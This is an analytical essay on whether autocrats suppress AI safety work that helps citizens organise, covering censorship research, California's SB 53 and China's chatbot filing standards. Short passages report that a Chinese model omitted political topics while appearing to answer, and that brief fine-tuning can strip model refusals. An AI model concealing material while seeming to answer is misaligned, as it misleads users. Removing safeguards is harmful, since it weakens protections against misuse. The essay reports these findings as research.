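If coordination goods threaten rulers because they help people protest, press freedom should lead to more protest, and protest should remove rulers from power. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith looked for both effects in their 2010 study of how long leaders stay in office.

There is fairly clear evidence that mass protest endangers leaders with small coalitions more than those with large ones. For leaders with the smallest coalitions, an increase of one standard deviation in mass protest over three years raised the risk of removal by about 20 to 30%, although this result was no longer statistically significant after controlling for repression. Protest had no measurable effect on the risk for leaders with the largest coalitions.

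Extra non-tax revenue worth 10% of GDP roughly halved the risk of removal for the same small-coalition leaders, and oil worth 10% of GDP cut it by about a fifth. When Bueno de Mesquita and Smith included oil and aid in the same model, neither effect was significant.

Measuring the effect of press freedom on protest is harder, because rulers prevent some protests, and those that still occur are a misleading sample of the ones that might have happened. To get around this, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith looked at earthquakes, which rulers cannot foresee. A serious earthquake raised protest by about a fifth of a standard deviation in the smallest-coalition systems. Moving up one level on a three-level scale of press freedom ("not free", "partially free" and "free") had a slightly larger effect.

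The comparison with an earthquake helps show how large the press effect is, but it does not make the effect more certain. Governments choose how free the press is, and may choose differently when unrest is already building. The protest counts are also a problem because they come from media reports. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith worried that journalists cover some countries better than others, so they compared each country with itself over time to reduce the bias. But when a government loosens its control of the press, newspapers can report protests that they previously had to ignore, so recorded protest would rise even if actual protest did not.

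Together, the two effects give a rough estimate of how dangerous a free press is to a ruler. A two-step move from "not free" to "free" would raise protest by about two fifths of a standard deviation and the risk of removal by about 8 to 11%, so a ruler with a 10% yearly risk would then face a risk of about 11%. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs's estimate implies a yearly risk of 24 to 28% for the same ruler. If the risk rose only to 11%, a ruler who cared only about expected revenue would not give up much more than 1% of it to keep the censors.

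This calculation covers only the danger that comes through protest. A free press could also bring a ruler down by showing the generals how unpopular he is, or by exposing where public money went. For both estimates to be right, those other routes would have to account for most of the danger. It seems more likely that the larger estimate is too high, partly because regimes in trouble lose control of their newspapers.

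### Is it coalition size, or just democracy?

The best-known statistical criticism of selectorate theory concerns the tests in *The Logic of Political Survival*. These tests were meant to show that the size of the winning coalition matters in its own right, not just as a stand-in for democracy. This is difficult to show because coalition size and democracy are strongly correlated (0.8, where 1 would mean they always moved together).

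The book controls for only the part of the democracy score that coalition size cannot predict. Clarke and Stone showed that this method attributes to coalition size any part of the result that either variable could explain, whereas an ordinary regression attributes that part to neither. They also showed that it gives the same estimate of coalition size's effect as leaving democracy out altogether.

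When they reran the regressions with the actual democracy score, 33 of the 70 results lost significance or changed sign. The original method exaggerated the effect of coalition size in 64 of the 70. In one model, larger coalitions went with higher government spending in the book's results but with lower spending in the corrected ones. The estimated effect on life expectancy was more than four times too large. For civil liberties, the result closest to premise 1, at least 95% of the effect disappeared.

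In *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) accepted Clarke and Stone's statistical point but not their conclusion. Morrow and colleagues ran new tests that separated coalition size from other elements of democracy, and reported that the results supported the theory for 28 of the 31 public goods and private benefits they examined. Clarke and Stone had used a different measure of coalition size relative to the selectorate, and found two results in favour of the theory, ten against and 17 inconclusive.

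Some of this disagreement may be impossible to settle with these data. A measure of coalition size with only five values will tend to explain less than a finer democracy score, even if coalition size is the real cause. Civil liberties are also so close to what people mean by democracy that controlling for one leaves little variation in the other to explain.

In *Selectorate Theory, the Democratic Peace, and Public Goods Provision*, Arena and Nicoletti (2014) question the theory's explanation of why democracies supply more public goods. Better regressions would not answer this objection, because coalition size and public goods could be correlated for some other reason. China is also a known difficulty for the theory, because it supplies far more roads, schools and vaccinations than one would expect from a ruler who answers to so few people.

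Most of this is compatible with Premise 1, that autocrats withhold coordination goods. They may do so because their coalitions are small or because of some other feature of autocracy. But if coalition size is not the cause, the theory is a poor guide to which autocrats will suppress these goods most, or to what happens when a ruler's inner circle shrinks.

Newer evidence raises a different doubt, about whether rulers suppress coordination goods selectively. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2025) find that freedoms decline the longer a leader stays in power, but so do public goods in general, while private rewards take a growing share. If rulers cut newspapers but protected clinics, freedoms would decline without a general decline in public goods. The finding is an average over many leaders, so some may still be selective, but selective suppression may be less common than Bueno de Mesquita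 and Downs suggested.

### What Chinese censors delete

Cross-national studies can show that a government is repressive, but they seldom show what it is trying to prevent. Chinese censorship provides more direct evidence because researchers can see which posts censors delete. If the theory is right, censors should delete posts that could help people organize more readily than posts that insult the government.

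Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2013) tested this in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*. They wrote software that downloaded millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites soon after they appeared, and went back later to see which were missing. The posts covered 85 topics, from the highly sensitive to the harmless. Censors had removed about 13% of them.

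The researchers then picked out 87 sudden bursts of discussion and sorted them by the event behind each one. An event had "collective action potential" if it involved a protest or a crowd offline, or people who had organised protests before, or nationalist feeling of a kind that had led to protests. Censors deleted heavily during those bursts. They deleted far less when people were discussing government policy, even when the posts were scathing. (Pornography and criticism of the censors themselves also disappeared quickly.)

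After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, a rumour spread in Zhejiang province that iodised salt protected against radiation, and people rushed to buy it. Censors removed posts about the rumour even though it had nothing to do with the government. They also removed posts that took the government's side in a dispute if the dispute had brought people onto the streets.

In an observational study like this, posts about protests may differ from other posts in ways the researchers did not measure. King, Pan and Roberts (2014) therefore ran an experiment, reported in *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China*. They opened accounts on 100 Chinese sites and submitted about 1,200 posts, randomly varying whether each post concerned a collective action event and whether it supported or criticised the government. Posts about collective action were roughly 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to be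 censored than posts about other events. Criticising the government made no clear difference. The team also set up a social media site in China to learn what censorship software and advice a new operator gets.

This is the best evidence for the idea behind coordination goods because it separates two uses of free speech that the term "press freedom" covers, complaining and organising, and shows that the censors targeted organising. If they treated AI the same way, they would probably leave up a post calling a chatbot dangerous but remove one telling angry parents where to gather outside the company's offices.

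Later research gives reason to be careful about the claim that Chinese censors tolerate criticism of the government. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, re-examined the 2013 evidence and found that some of the tolerated criticism concerned policies on which the government had asked for comments. When they excluded those cases, the censors appeared much less tolerant. People may have been allowed to criticize a draft law because the government had invited comments, without being allowed to criticize the government more generally.

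Companies delete most of the censored posts on Chinese social media, and their interests differ from the state's. *The Limits of Commercialized Censorship in China* (Miller, 2018) uses leaked documents from Sina Weibo, a microblogging site, and finds that the company disobeyed 16% of the government's directives. It feared losing users if it censored more strictly than its competitor Tencent. A post may therefore survive because of a company's commercial judgement, which would make its survival weak evidence of what the Communist Party tolerates.

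In *Who Not What*, Gallagher and Miller (2021) argue that control often depends on who is posting. They studied which users social media companies reported to the government and found that content mattered less than earlier research suggested. The state worried about influential people outside the Party who could gather a following. This fits the theory quite well, because a potential leader is useful to an opposition whatever he posts about. But the finding also means that an experiment with unknown accounts may underestimate the risk to a famous critic.

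The censors also left up some posts that could help people organise. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2017), in *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?*, examined 13.2 billion Weibo posts from 2009 to 2013 and found millions that discussed protests. These posts predicted where protests would happen, so a government may leave some of them up for the police to read.

All of the original fieldwork dates from the early 2010s, before Xi Jinping's government tightened control over prominent bloggers. The finding that censors fear collective action has held up better than the finding that they leave critics alone.

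### Universities and the internet

Bueno de Mesquita and Downs list accessible higher education as a coordination good, and China has expanded it. About 10% of young people entered higher education in 1998, and by 2023 the official rate was 60%. The expansion began only a decade after students led the protests in Tiananmen Square, so the government almost certainly knew that students could organize mass protests.

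The Soviet Union is another example, after China. In a comment on *Building Blocks of Politics*, a reader who had benefited from the Soviet system said it offered free higher education to anyone who could pass the exams. This is one person's recollection, but the Soviet Union did train very large numbers of engineers and scientists while still restricting the press. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs estimated that coordination goods cut survival by 15 to 20%, but that figure is for press freedom and civil liberties, and they published none for universities.

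The spread of the internet in China is just as hard to reconcile with the theory, because the internet makes it much easier for strangers to find one another. China had 111 million users at the end of 2005, the year Bueno de Mesquita and Downs published their essay, and about 1.1 billion at the end of 2024.

One reply is that neither is really a coordination good, because both matter a great deal to the economy as well as to politics. The theory sorts public goods into two kinds, which leaves no place for goods like these, and it does not predict whether economic or political considerations will prevail.

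A second reply is that rulers supply these goods in a form less useful to their opponents. In the original essay, Bueno de Mesquita and Downs already described how China allowed the internet but limited the number of gateways and set up a special internet police. Chinese universities, which Party committees oversee, teach engineering alongside compulsory politics courses. Perry (2020), in *Educated Acquiescence*, argues that the state has also won over academics with money, status and a say in policy, so many have good reason not to cause trouble.

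Teaching itself can make students more supportive of their system of government. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) studied a new politics curriculum that Chinese provinces introduced in high schools in different years. They surveyed Peking University students who had studied the old or the new version. Those who had studied the new version thought better of China's system of government and were more sceptical of free markets, as the government had intended.

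This second reply risks explaining any outcome. If an autocrat bans a good, that can be taken as evidence that it was a coordination good, and if he supplies it, as evidence that he has neutralised it. To be useful, the claim has to imply that these goods still cause rulers trouble when the controls are weak, and that the controls reduce that trouble.

The first part has decent evidence. *Chaos on Campus* (Dahlum and Wig, 2021) found that protests became more common in places across Africa and Central America that gained universities. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) studied VK, Russia's dominant social network, during the protests of 2011. VK had spread early to the home towns of people who happened to study alongside its founder, so the study could compare cities where VK use differed for reasons that had little to do with politics. A 10%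 increase in VK use raised the probability of a protest by 4.6% and the number of protesters by 19%.

VK seems to have worked by making it easier to coordinate rather than by spreading criticism of the government. Support for the government was higher where VK was more common. A public good can therefore help people organise without making them more hostile to the ruler, which is close to what Bueno de Mesquita and Downs had in mind.

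The evidence that controls work is more mixed. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave university students in Beijing free tools for getting past the state's internet filters and followed them for 18 months. Access alone did not lead the students to seek out politically sensitive news. When the researchers also temporarily encouraged them to read foreign news, many kept reading it after the encouragement ended, and their knowledge and political attitudes changed. The filters seem to work partly because people don't know what they are missing. This form of control takes less effort than blocking everyone who tries to get past the filters, but it may be more fragile.

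In *Social Media and Collective Action in China* (2024), Qin, Strömberg and Wu found that Weibo helped protests and strikes spread from city to city between 2009 and 2017, even though it was heavily censored and carried hardly any posts that openly helped to organise them. People apparently needed only to learn that others elsewhere had protested. China's government has accepted the risk that unrest will spread this way for the sake of an online economy, much as the ruler in the earlier example would tolerate a free press if censoring it cost enough.

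## Which parts of AI safety are coordination goods

Like universities and the internet, AI safety is hard to classify because people use it for many purposes. Checking premise 2, that AI safety contains both coordination goods and general public goods, means going through its activities one at a time.

### Three questions to ask of a safety activity

Three questions can show whether a safety activity helps people organise against a ruler.

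1. **Does it need people outside the state to investigate, publish, associate or sue?** A company can lock up its model files without anyone exercising a political freedom. A newspaper needs several such freedoms to test a welfare office's software and print the results.
2. **Who receives the result?** In the model of revolt described earlier, people join in when they expect others to. A finding that everyone has read can change those expectations, while the same finding in a regulator's files cannot.
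3. **Can the skills, networks or legal standing be turned on the ruler?** Methods that work on a company's chatbot may work on a ministry's. A group that wins a lawsuit over a company's test records comes out of it with members, donors and a precedent.

The third question has already come up in practice. Between January 2018 and February 2019, Human Rights Watch (2019) reverse-engineered a phone app, publicly available at the time, that police in Xinjiang, in western China, used to connect to the region's mass surveillance system. The app's design showed that police were collecting data on 36 types of people, including those who had stopped using smartphones, and were checking phones for 51 internet tools considered suspicious, including WhatsApp. Auditing a company's product for hidden data collection would take much the same skills.

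Human Rights Watch, which is based in New York, used the findings to call for sanctions against the region's Party secretary. The case therefore shows what such skills can expose, but not what a ruler will allow at home. It also doesn't show that anyone in Xinjiang was better able to organise afterwards.

By definition, a coordination good must also have relatively little effect on economic growth, which the three questions do not cover. Nobody seems to have measured what independent scrutiny of AI is worth to an economy. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that outside audits would let businesses adopt AI and invest in it with more confidence. If so, a ruler who suppressed audits would lose some growth, and audits would be a mixed case, like universities. The table below therefore sorts ten activities by their political use alone.

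| Activity | Does it need outsiders' freedoms? | Who receives the result? | Can people turn it on the ruler? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | No | The developer and its users | Hardly | General public good, unless the state chooses what the model must refuse |
| Output filters | No | Whoever writes the list of forbidden output | No | Control-oriented if the state writes the list |
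| Securing model weights | No | The developer, and everyone whom a stolen model might harm | No, and it also keeps outside examiners away | General public good |
| Shutdown mechanisms | No | Whoever holds the switch | No | General public good, or control-oriented if the state holds the switch |
| Labels that trace content to users | No | Platforms and police | No, since they expose anonymous critics | Control-oriented |
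| Tests filed with a regulator | No | Officials | Only if officials leak or resign | Control-oriented |
| Published tests | Yes | Anyone | Yes, both the findings and the skills | Coordination good |
| Incident reporting | Only if outsiders can report or read | Officials, or the public | Yes, if the reports are public | Depends on access |
| Third-party audits | Partly, since a licensed firm will do | The company, and sometimes regulators or the public | Yes, if auditors choose their subjects and publish | Depends on the auditor's freedom |
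| Whistleblower protection | Yes, including courts that will rule against the powerful | Officials, or the press | Yes, if it covers state employees and disclosure to the press | Coordination good in its broad form |

### The same test, filed or published

Testing takes up two rows because the same test has different political uses depending on whether the results are published. Suppose a red team sends a chatbot 1,000 requests for forbidden help and the chatbot complies with 80. If the team reports the result only to a regulator, officials can order a repair or ignore the problem, and the public won't know which. If the team publishes it, parents and reporters can ask why a product that failed 8% of its tests is on sale, and why the regulator allowed it.

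California's SB 53, a law of September 2025, is a real example. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), members of the public can submit reports too, but the reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, so outsiders have no right to see them.

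The law's protection for whistleblowers is similar. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that employees who manage the risk of critical incidents can report a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken the law. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Employees can report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not to newspapers. Outside firms that evaluate models get no protection.

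An earlier version of the bill would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but the auditor would have sent the attorney general only a summary, exempt from the public-records law. Legislators dropped the requirement before the bill passed.

Much of SB 53 is thus control-oriented, because it sends information to the government rather than the public, even though a democratic legislature passed it. But it also requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, and Californian reporters are free to investigate these companies without relying on the law.

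Audits vary even more. Brundage and colleagues find that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any outside assessment that uses confidential information. They want auditors to be free from commercial and political influence, and propose a non-profit body to accredit auditors and remove bad ones, with the government giving final approval to its standards. In a democracy, control over accreditation might keep out firms that sell easy passes, but an autocrat could use it to exclude critical auditors.

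A company can also promise frequent audits without exposing itself to much public scrutiny. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies on their written safety commitments. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, which is not a democracy, gets the highest score for external audit and third-party review, at 90%, compared with 75% for Anthropic and 50% for OpenAI. G42 has promised an annual external audit of whether it complies with its own framework. This may be a useful discipline, but an auditor hired to check a company against its own rules doesn't have to publish anything for citizens to read.

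### Where "public good" is a loose fit

The clearest public good in AI safety is the absence of a catastrophe. If a safeguard stops someone from releasing an engineered virus, everyone benefits and nobody can keep the benefit from anyone else. But the activities that produce this safety are often easier to restrict. A company charges for access to its well-behaved model. Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, the public might get a redacted audit report, while the company's board and in some cases a regulator would get the full text. A confidential audit is closer to what economists call a "club good", which many people can share but its owner can deny to outsiders.

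Whistleblower protection is a legal right of particular employees, and the public gains only from what they disclose. It also helps to distinguish published tests from the freedom to publish them. The freedom to write such reports about anything is very useful to an opposition, even if a single report about one chatbot may not be.

A filter that hides criticism of the ruler is hardly a public good, since it benefits the ruler and harms its users. In selectorate theory, it resembles spending on police more than spending on clinics. Contracts to test or filter models can be private rewards if they go to companies that the ruler's supporters own. A growing government budget for "AI safety" could therefore pay for general public goods, control or patronage, and the theory implies that a ruler has a different reason to fund each.

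### Teaching a model what to refuse

Developers can train a model to refuse by showing it forbidden requests paired with refusals, or by rewarding refusals and penalising compliance. The procedure is the same for any topic. If developers replace questions about nerve agents with questions about a banned protest, the model will learn to refuse those instead.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, make the same point about content moderation, which can promote safety or enforce an ideology. They looked for ideological enforcement in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, by asking it to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed.

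The model refused or returned a blank on only 12 topics. On another 72, the reasoning dealt with the topic but the final answer contained none of its keywords. Neither happened with 20 comparison topics, such as the blocking of the Suez Canal in 2021. Most of the 72 evasive answers concerned criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. King, Pan and Roberts's work on Chinese social media would predict the evasion on collective action.

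The test cannot show how the material went missing. The cause might be the model's original training text, later training or a filter on the finished answer. Counting keywords is also crude, because an answer can address a subject in other words. But the study shows that a model can suppress political material while appearing to answer, so a low refusal rate is poor evidence that a model is uncensored.

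A censor could use the same 646 prompts to test a model's censorship by counting refusals as passes instead of failures. China's official test questions on forbidden subjects work roughly this way.

Progress in making safeguards harder to remove would also help the censor. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, reviews this research. It reports that a few steps of further training can often remove a model's refusals. Researchers have also reversed attempts to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in some cases by training it on as few as ten unrelated examples.

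Keeping hazardous material out of the original training data works much better, because nobody can reactivate knowledge that the model never had. Studies have found that this does not harm performance on unrelated tasks. Tse and colleagues recommend the method for hazards such as dangerous biology. The same method applied to a country's political history would leave gaps that users could not easily repair by retraining the model. Users could still paste the missing documents into a prompt, which also limits the method's value against weapons.

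An autocrat therefore has good reason to support research on alignment training, whichever subjects he wants models to avoid. The research does not require him to let anyone investigate the state or publish anything about it. Coordination goods make it easier for people to organise, but alignment training makes it harder if he uses it for political censorship.

### Open weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish their models' weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that this lets more people study a model and test it for weaknesses, and lets users run it on their own devices without sending sensitive data to someone else's servers. A dissident who runs a model this way leaves no company log of prompts for the police to demand.

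Tse and colleagues list transparency and oversight first among the benefits of open weights. Outsiders can check whether a developer's claims match the model's behaviour, and some research on a model's inner workings is impossible without the weights. They also list features of open weights that worry safety researchers and would worry a ruler. The developer cannot see how people use the model, and users can remove any label that marks its output as AI-made. A skilled team can remove the safeguards and share the altered version with people who lack the skill to do so themselves. If the safeguard was a political filter, the same team could restore the blocked answers for thousands of users. Nobody can recall published weights, so a ruler who regretted allowing their release could not reverse it the way he could close a newspaper.

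All this makes open weights look like a coordination good, but they also have a large economic use because they spare other companies the expense of training a model from scratch. A ruler who wants AI throughout the economy therefore has reason to encourage them. Under the strict definition, open weights belong with the internet among goods that matter a great deal to both growth and politics. Few dissidents could run the largest models anyway, since that takes substantial computing power and expertise. Qiu and colleagues warn that open weights can also spread a ruler's preferences abroad if foreign companies build products on a model without noticing what it leaves out.

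Open weights give people the material to scrutinize a model, but not the right to publish what they find. A government can let everyone download a model and still punish someone who reports that the police are misusing it. Foreigners can publish more freely, and some have used open weights to test Chinese models.

A government may restrict open-weight models for reasons other than fear of scrutiny. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes a dilemma in which some models might enable serious misuse if released, even with safeguards, while others might concentrate a great deal of power if they stay closed. Z.AI took a middle course with GLM-5.3, citing the danger of misuse. According to Tse and colleagues, only selected security partners could test the model at first. Wider access followed, and the company published the full weights after it had finished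 its safety evaluations, allowing anyone with the means to examine the model.

### Findings too dangerous to publish

Some test results would help attackers. If a chatbot can guide a beginner through dangerous work with viruses, a full transcript of the test might also guide one. Keeping such a transcript secret is reasonable in any political system, but it also gives a ruler a respectable excuse for hiding other things.

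Biosecurity researchers already have ways of publishing part of what they know. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) examines how much language models help novices with computer-based biology that could also serve harmful purposes. It gives combined results and leaves out operational detail. It argues that concealing the evidence would obscure a fast-changing risk and hold back efforts to govern it. *BioDisclose* (2026) tests whether models reveal hazardous biomedical information. It publishes descriptions of its 24 core scenarios with placeholders for the sensitive parts, as well as the scoring rules, the analysis code and the overall results for each model. It restricts access to material that could help an attacker.

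A dangerous finding keeps most of its political value when a report omits the laboratory steps. A citizen who wants to hold a company or ministry to account needs to know which model failed, how often, and when the people in charge found out, and none of these facts tells a reader how to cause harm. Omitting the steps but naming the model therefore looks like a precaution against misuse, while withholding the name long after the company has fixed the fault is harder to explain that way.

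Redaction makes readers more dependent on the testers, because they cannot repeat the test without the original prompts. If the testers need a state licence, readers also have to trust the state. It therefore matters who decides what to leave out and whether anyone outside the government can challenge the decision.

### Is AI evaluation politically harmless?

Perhaps a ruler has nothing to fear from people who test chatbots. There are few of them, their reports are technical, and a benchmark score gives nobody a reason to fill a square. If their work barely helps an opposition, it is not a coordination good, however much freedom it requires. One of Qiu and colleagues' results fits this view. They detected no censored answers on the 22 topics in technology and science, while law, politics and history were the subjects that DeepSeek avoided most often. (The 22 topics did come from suppressed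 articles, so somebody had once thought them worth censoring.)

In the earlier invented example, a free press added six percentage points to a ruler's yearly risk of losing power, and preventing that was worth up to 6.25% of revenue. If freedom for AI evaluators alone added only 0.1 points, preventing it would be worth about 0.1% of revenue. Even a small economic gain from honest testing would then justify leaving the evaluators free.

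The usual reply to this objection would be that the coordination good is the right to investigate and publish, which a ruler cannot easily grant for AI alone. Courts, hospitals and police forces use AI, so people who are free to investigate AI can investigate those institutions too. Judges who protect a chatbot's critics from a powerful company may later protect people who criticize a minister. If there were a one in ten chance that freedom for AI evaluators would lead to a free press, the expected risk would rise by 0.6 percentage points, and suppression would be worth about 0.6% of revenue instead of 0.1%.

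Environmental campaigns are a good test of this reply because they too began with technical questions that seemed safer than politics. In the mid-1980s, a small group in Budapest formed the Danube Circle to oppose a dam at Nagymaros. The Wilson Center's *Encounters with Wild Capitalism*, a summary of a talk by Krista Harper, describes how this seemingly single-issue movement began a broad critique of state socialism and drew thousands to its demonstrations. In Bulgaria, the environmental group Ecoglasnost led a march on parliament on 3 November 1989. A week later, party colleagues removed the country's Communist leader, Todor Zhivkov, much as insiders would later remove Bouteflika and al-Bashir.

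Dawson (1996), in *Eco-Nationalism*, argues that anti-nuclear activism in the late Soviet Union was primarily a surrogate for nationalism, and that it largely disappeared once the Soviet Union did. This supports the reply, since it suggests that people can use a permitted subject to pursue a forbidden one. But it also suggests that a permitted subject is dangerous to a regime only where people already have a grievance to bring to it. Goble (2025), in the commentary *Environmental Protest in Russia Again a Seedbed of Political Opposition*, sees nominally apolitical protests in present-day Russia drawing people into politics again, while the government tries to buy off the activists.

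The main counterevidence comes from China. *Self-Limiting Organizations and Codependent State–Society Relations* introduces a study of Chinese groups working on the environment, HIV/AIDS, and the lives of gay and lesbian people. The state gave these groups the most room when their work served its goals. Their leaders kept to narrow aims and avoided anything that might look threatening, and on the whole these adaptations limited the groups more than direct repression did. The groups probably helped the government last by easing problems that could have turned people against it. This suggests that a ruler can open one field to outsiders without opening the others.

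Neither set of cases is a fair sample. People remember the environmental groups of 1989 because the governments they opposed fell, and those governments were already losing Moscow's support. The Chinese study was designed around groups that had learned to get along with the state, and it has less coverage of those the state crushed.

The Chinese groups had permission, which officials could give to one group and refuse to another. A right would let a group carry on after officials objected, but only if courts or newspapers could protect it. The reply is convincing about rights, because other critics could use those courts and newspapers too, but much less convincing about permissions. A ruler who wants outsiders to test AI can license a few laboratories and tell them which systems to leave alone, with little political risk.

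Premise 2 therefore holds in a modest form. AI safety includes coordination goods, but they are mostly familiar ones, such as a free press and independent courts, applied to AI. A ruler who withholds them is probably more worried about their other uses than about AI evaluators.

How easily people can organise still depends partly on the subject. A dam threatens people in one valley, who know their neighbours and can meet, whereas people misled by a chatbot are scattered and many will never find out. The closest AI equivalents of the Nagymaros dam are systems that many people in one place resent, such as police cameras with face recognition or software that allocates school places. An autocrat has more reason to keep independent evaluators away from those systems than from a benchmark on virus biology.

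## Safety as content control in China's binding rules

A Chinese laboratory can build a chatbot for its own researchers without coming under the country's main rules on generative AI, but it may have to test the chatbot for forbidden content and register it with the government before opening it to the public. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) impose this duty on services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", in the English text from AGORA's archive of AI laws. This wording is close to Bueno de Mesquita and Downs's idea of a coordination good, since it singles out services that could help people form a common opinion and act on it.

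That is initial support for premise 3, that autocrats back the kind of AI safety that gives them control, but Chinese regulators had already used the phrase for social media and recommendation algorithms before they applied it to chatbots. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the AI rules as an extension of the existing censorship system. Whether "content control" is a fair name for the whole system depends on what else the rules require.

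### Duties to the regulator and duties to the public

No Chinese regulator has more power over AI, data and online services than the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which has led work on most of the binding rules. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, co-signed several of them. Nearly every set of rules includes some duties that serve the regulator and some that serve users.

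| Rules | In force | Duties that serve the regulator | Duties that serve users or the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | File details of algorithms that could shape opinion or mobilise people | Let users switch off personalised recommendations |
| Deep synthesis (AI-made or altered media) | January 2023 | Check users' real identities | Label altered media |
| Generative AI | August 2023 | Assess and file services; report illegal content and users; explain training data on request | Protect users' prompts; answer complaints; guard minors against overuse |
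| Content labelling | September 2025 | Keep records of users who receive content without a visible label | Tell people that content is AI-made |
| Human-like AI services | July 2026 | Assess services before launch and again as they grow | Protect minors and elderly users; let users leave; limit the use of private chats |

The political purpose is explicit in some of these texts. Article 4 of the deep synthesis provisions (*互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定*) requires companies to keep to the correct political direction and guide public opinion correctly. Article 6 bans fake news made with the technology and requires anyone who republishes AI-made news to take it from an approved news source.

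The generative AI measures give users some rights. Companies may not collect unnecessary personal information, and users can ask them to correct or delete what they hold. Users can also find out what a chatbot is for, and complain to the company or to the authorities. But none of the rules in the table seems to require a company to publish its safety assessment, including how often its chatbot failed tests, and officials who see an assessment must keep its commercial secrets.

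Complaints help the government in much the same way. Each one goes from one person to a company or a government office, so officials learn about a fault while the people it harmed may never find each other.

Labels serve both users and the police. A visible label warns viewers that a video is artificial, and hidden data in the file identifies the company that made it. A user can ask for a version without the visible label, but the company must then keep a record, for at least six months, of who received it.

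The rules have multiplied since 2025. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026, adding an article that promises state support for AI research and computing power, along with closer monitoring of risks. Lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun report in a briefing, *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), that ten government departments issued measures on the ethical review of AI that spring. The CAC also published draft rules on digital humans, which are artificial characters that look human.

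### How a company files a chatbot

When filing, a provider submits a public AI service and its safety assessment to the regulator before launch. The tests come from a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). TC260, a committee of the Standardization Administration of China that writes technical standards for AI and cybersecurity, proposed the standard. Its drafters included the universities, Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

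This kind of standard is formally a recommendation, and its test methods are "for reference". But its stated purpose is to support filing, so a company that ignored it would need some other way to satisfy the regulator.

A company that wants to launch a text chatbot begins with the training data. Before it collects anything from a source, which may be an entire website, it examines a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not use the source. It samples the data again after collecting it and filters everything before training. Then, in a manual check of at least 4,000 items, at least 96% must be acceptable, and in an automated check of at least 10% of the data, at least 98% must be acceptable.

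This could leave large gaps in a model's knowledge. A website with good coverage of economics would fail if 6% of its pages discussed forbidden politics.

The company also needs its own test material:

- a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, which it updates every week
- a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks, which it updates every month
- at least 500 questions that the model must refuse to answer
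- at least 500 questions that the model must not refuse.

The last set includes questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". The company therefore has to train its chatbot to discuss China in a way that officials will accept, because a chatbot that refuses to discuss China would fail.

Staff ask the model at least 1,000 questions from the main bank and judge the answers, and software judges the answers to at least 1,000 more. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks. The company also tests the model on at least 300 questions from each refusal set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the permitted ones.

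The company then submits its assessment to the CAC, which also checks models itself. Pan and Xu quote a Carnegie Endowment report that specialised CAC teams audited models with a strong focus on politically sensitive questions. They also cite official figures showing that 238 services completed filing in 2024. By November 2025 the totals had reached 611 services and 306 apps, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia.

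After launch, the company must also monitor what people type, suspend users who repeatedly enter forbidden material, and repeat the safety assessment whenever it makes important updates. If the model runs on a phone or laptop, the service must check its output against a keyword list and keep logs that it can upload or export. This removes much of the privacy a dissident might hope for from a local model, but it would not affect someone who downloaded open weights and ran them without the company's software.

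### What the 31 risks are

The first eight risks on the list are types of content that violate "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official moral and political principles, starting with incitement to overthrow the socialist system. The remaining risks are more varied. The table groups the risks by whom each rule mainly protects and gives the minimum number of test questions and keywords the standard requires for each group.

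| Group | What it includes | Risks | Minimum questions | Minimum keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political control | Subversion; harm to national security, interests or image; separatism and threats to unity or stability; terrorism and extremism; ethnic hatred; false and harmful information; anything else the law prohibits | 7 | 350 | 1,400 |
| User protection | Nine kinds of discrimination; seven violations of personal rights, including health, privacy and reputation; two kinds of unreliable answer | 18 | 630 | 900 |
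| Other | Violence and pornography; five commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 6 | 150 | 200 |

Only the first three risks in the political group are plainly about protecting the state. Most governments want to keep chatbots from promoting terrorism or ethnic hatred, but these risks count as political here because Chinese authorities can stretch "extremism" or "false and harmful information" to cover peaceful critics. Counting only the first three as political would give three political risks, 18 user-protection risks and ten others. Either way, user protection makes up more than half the list.

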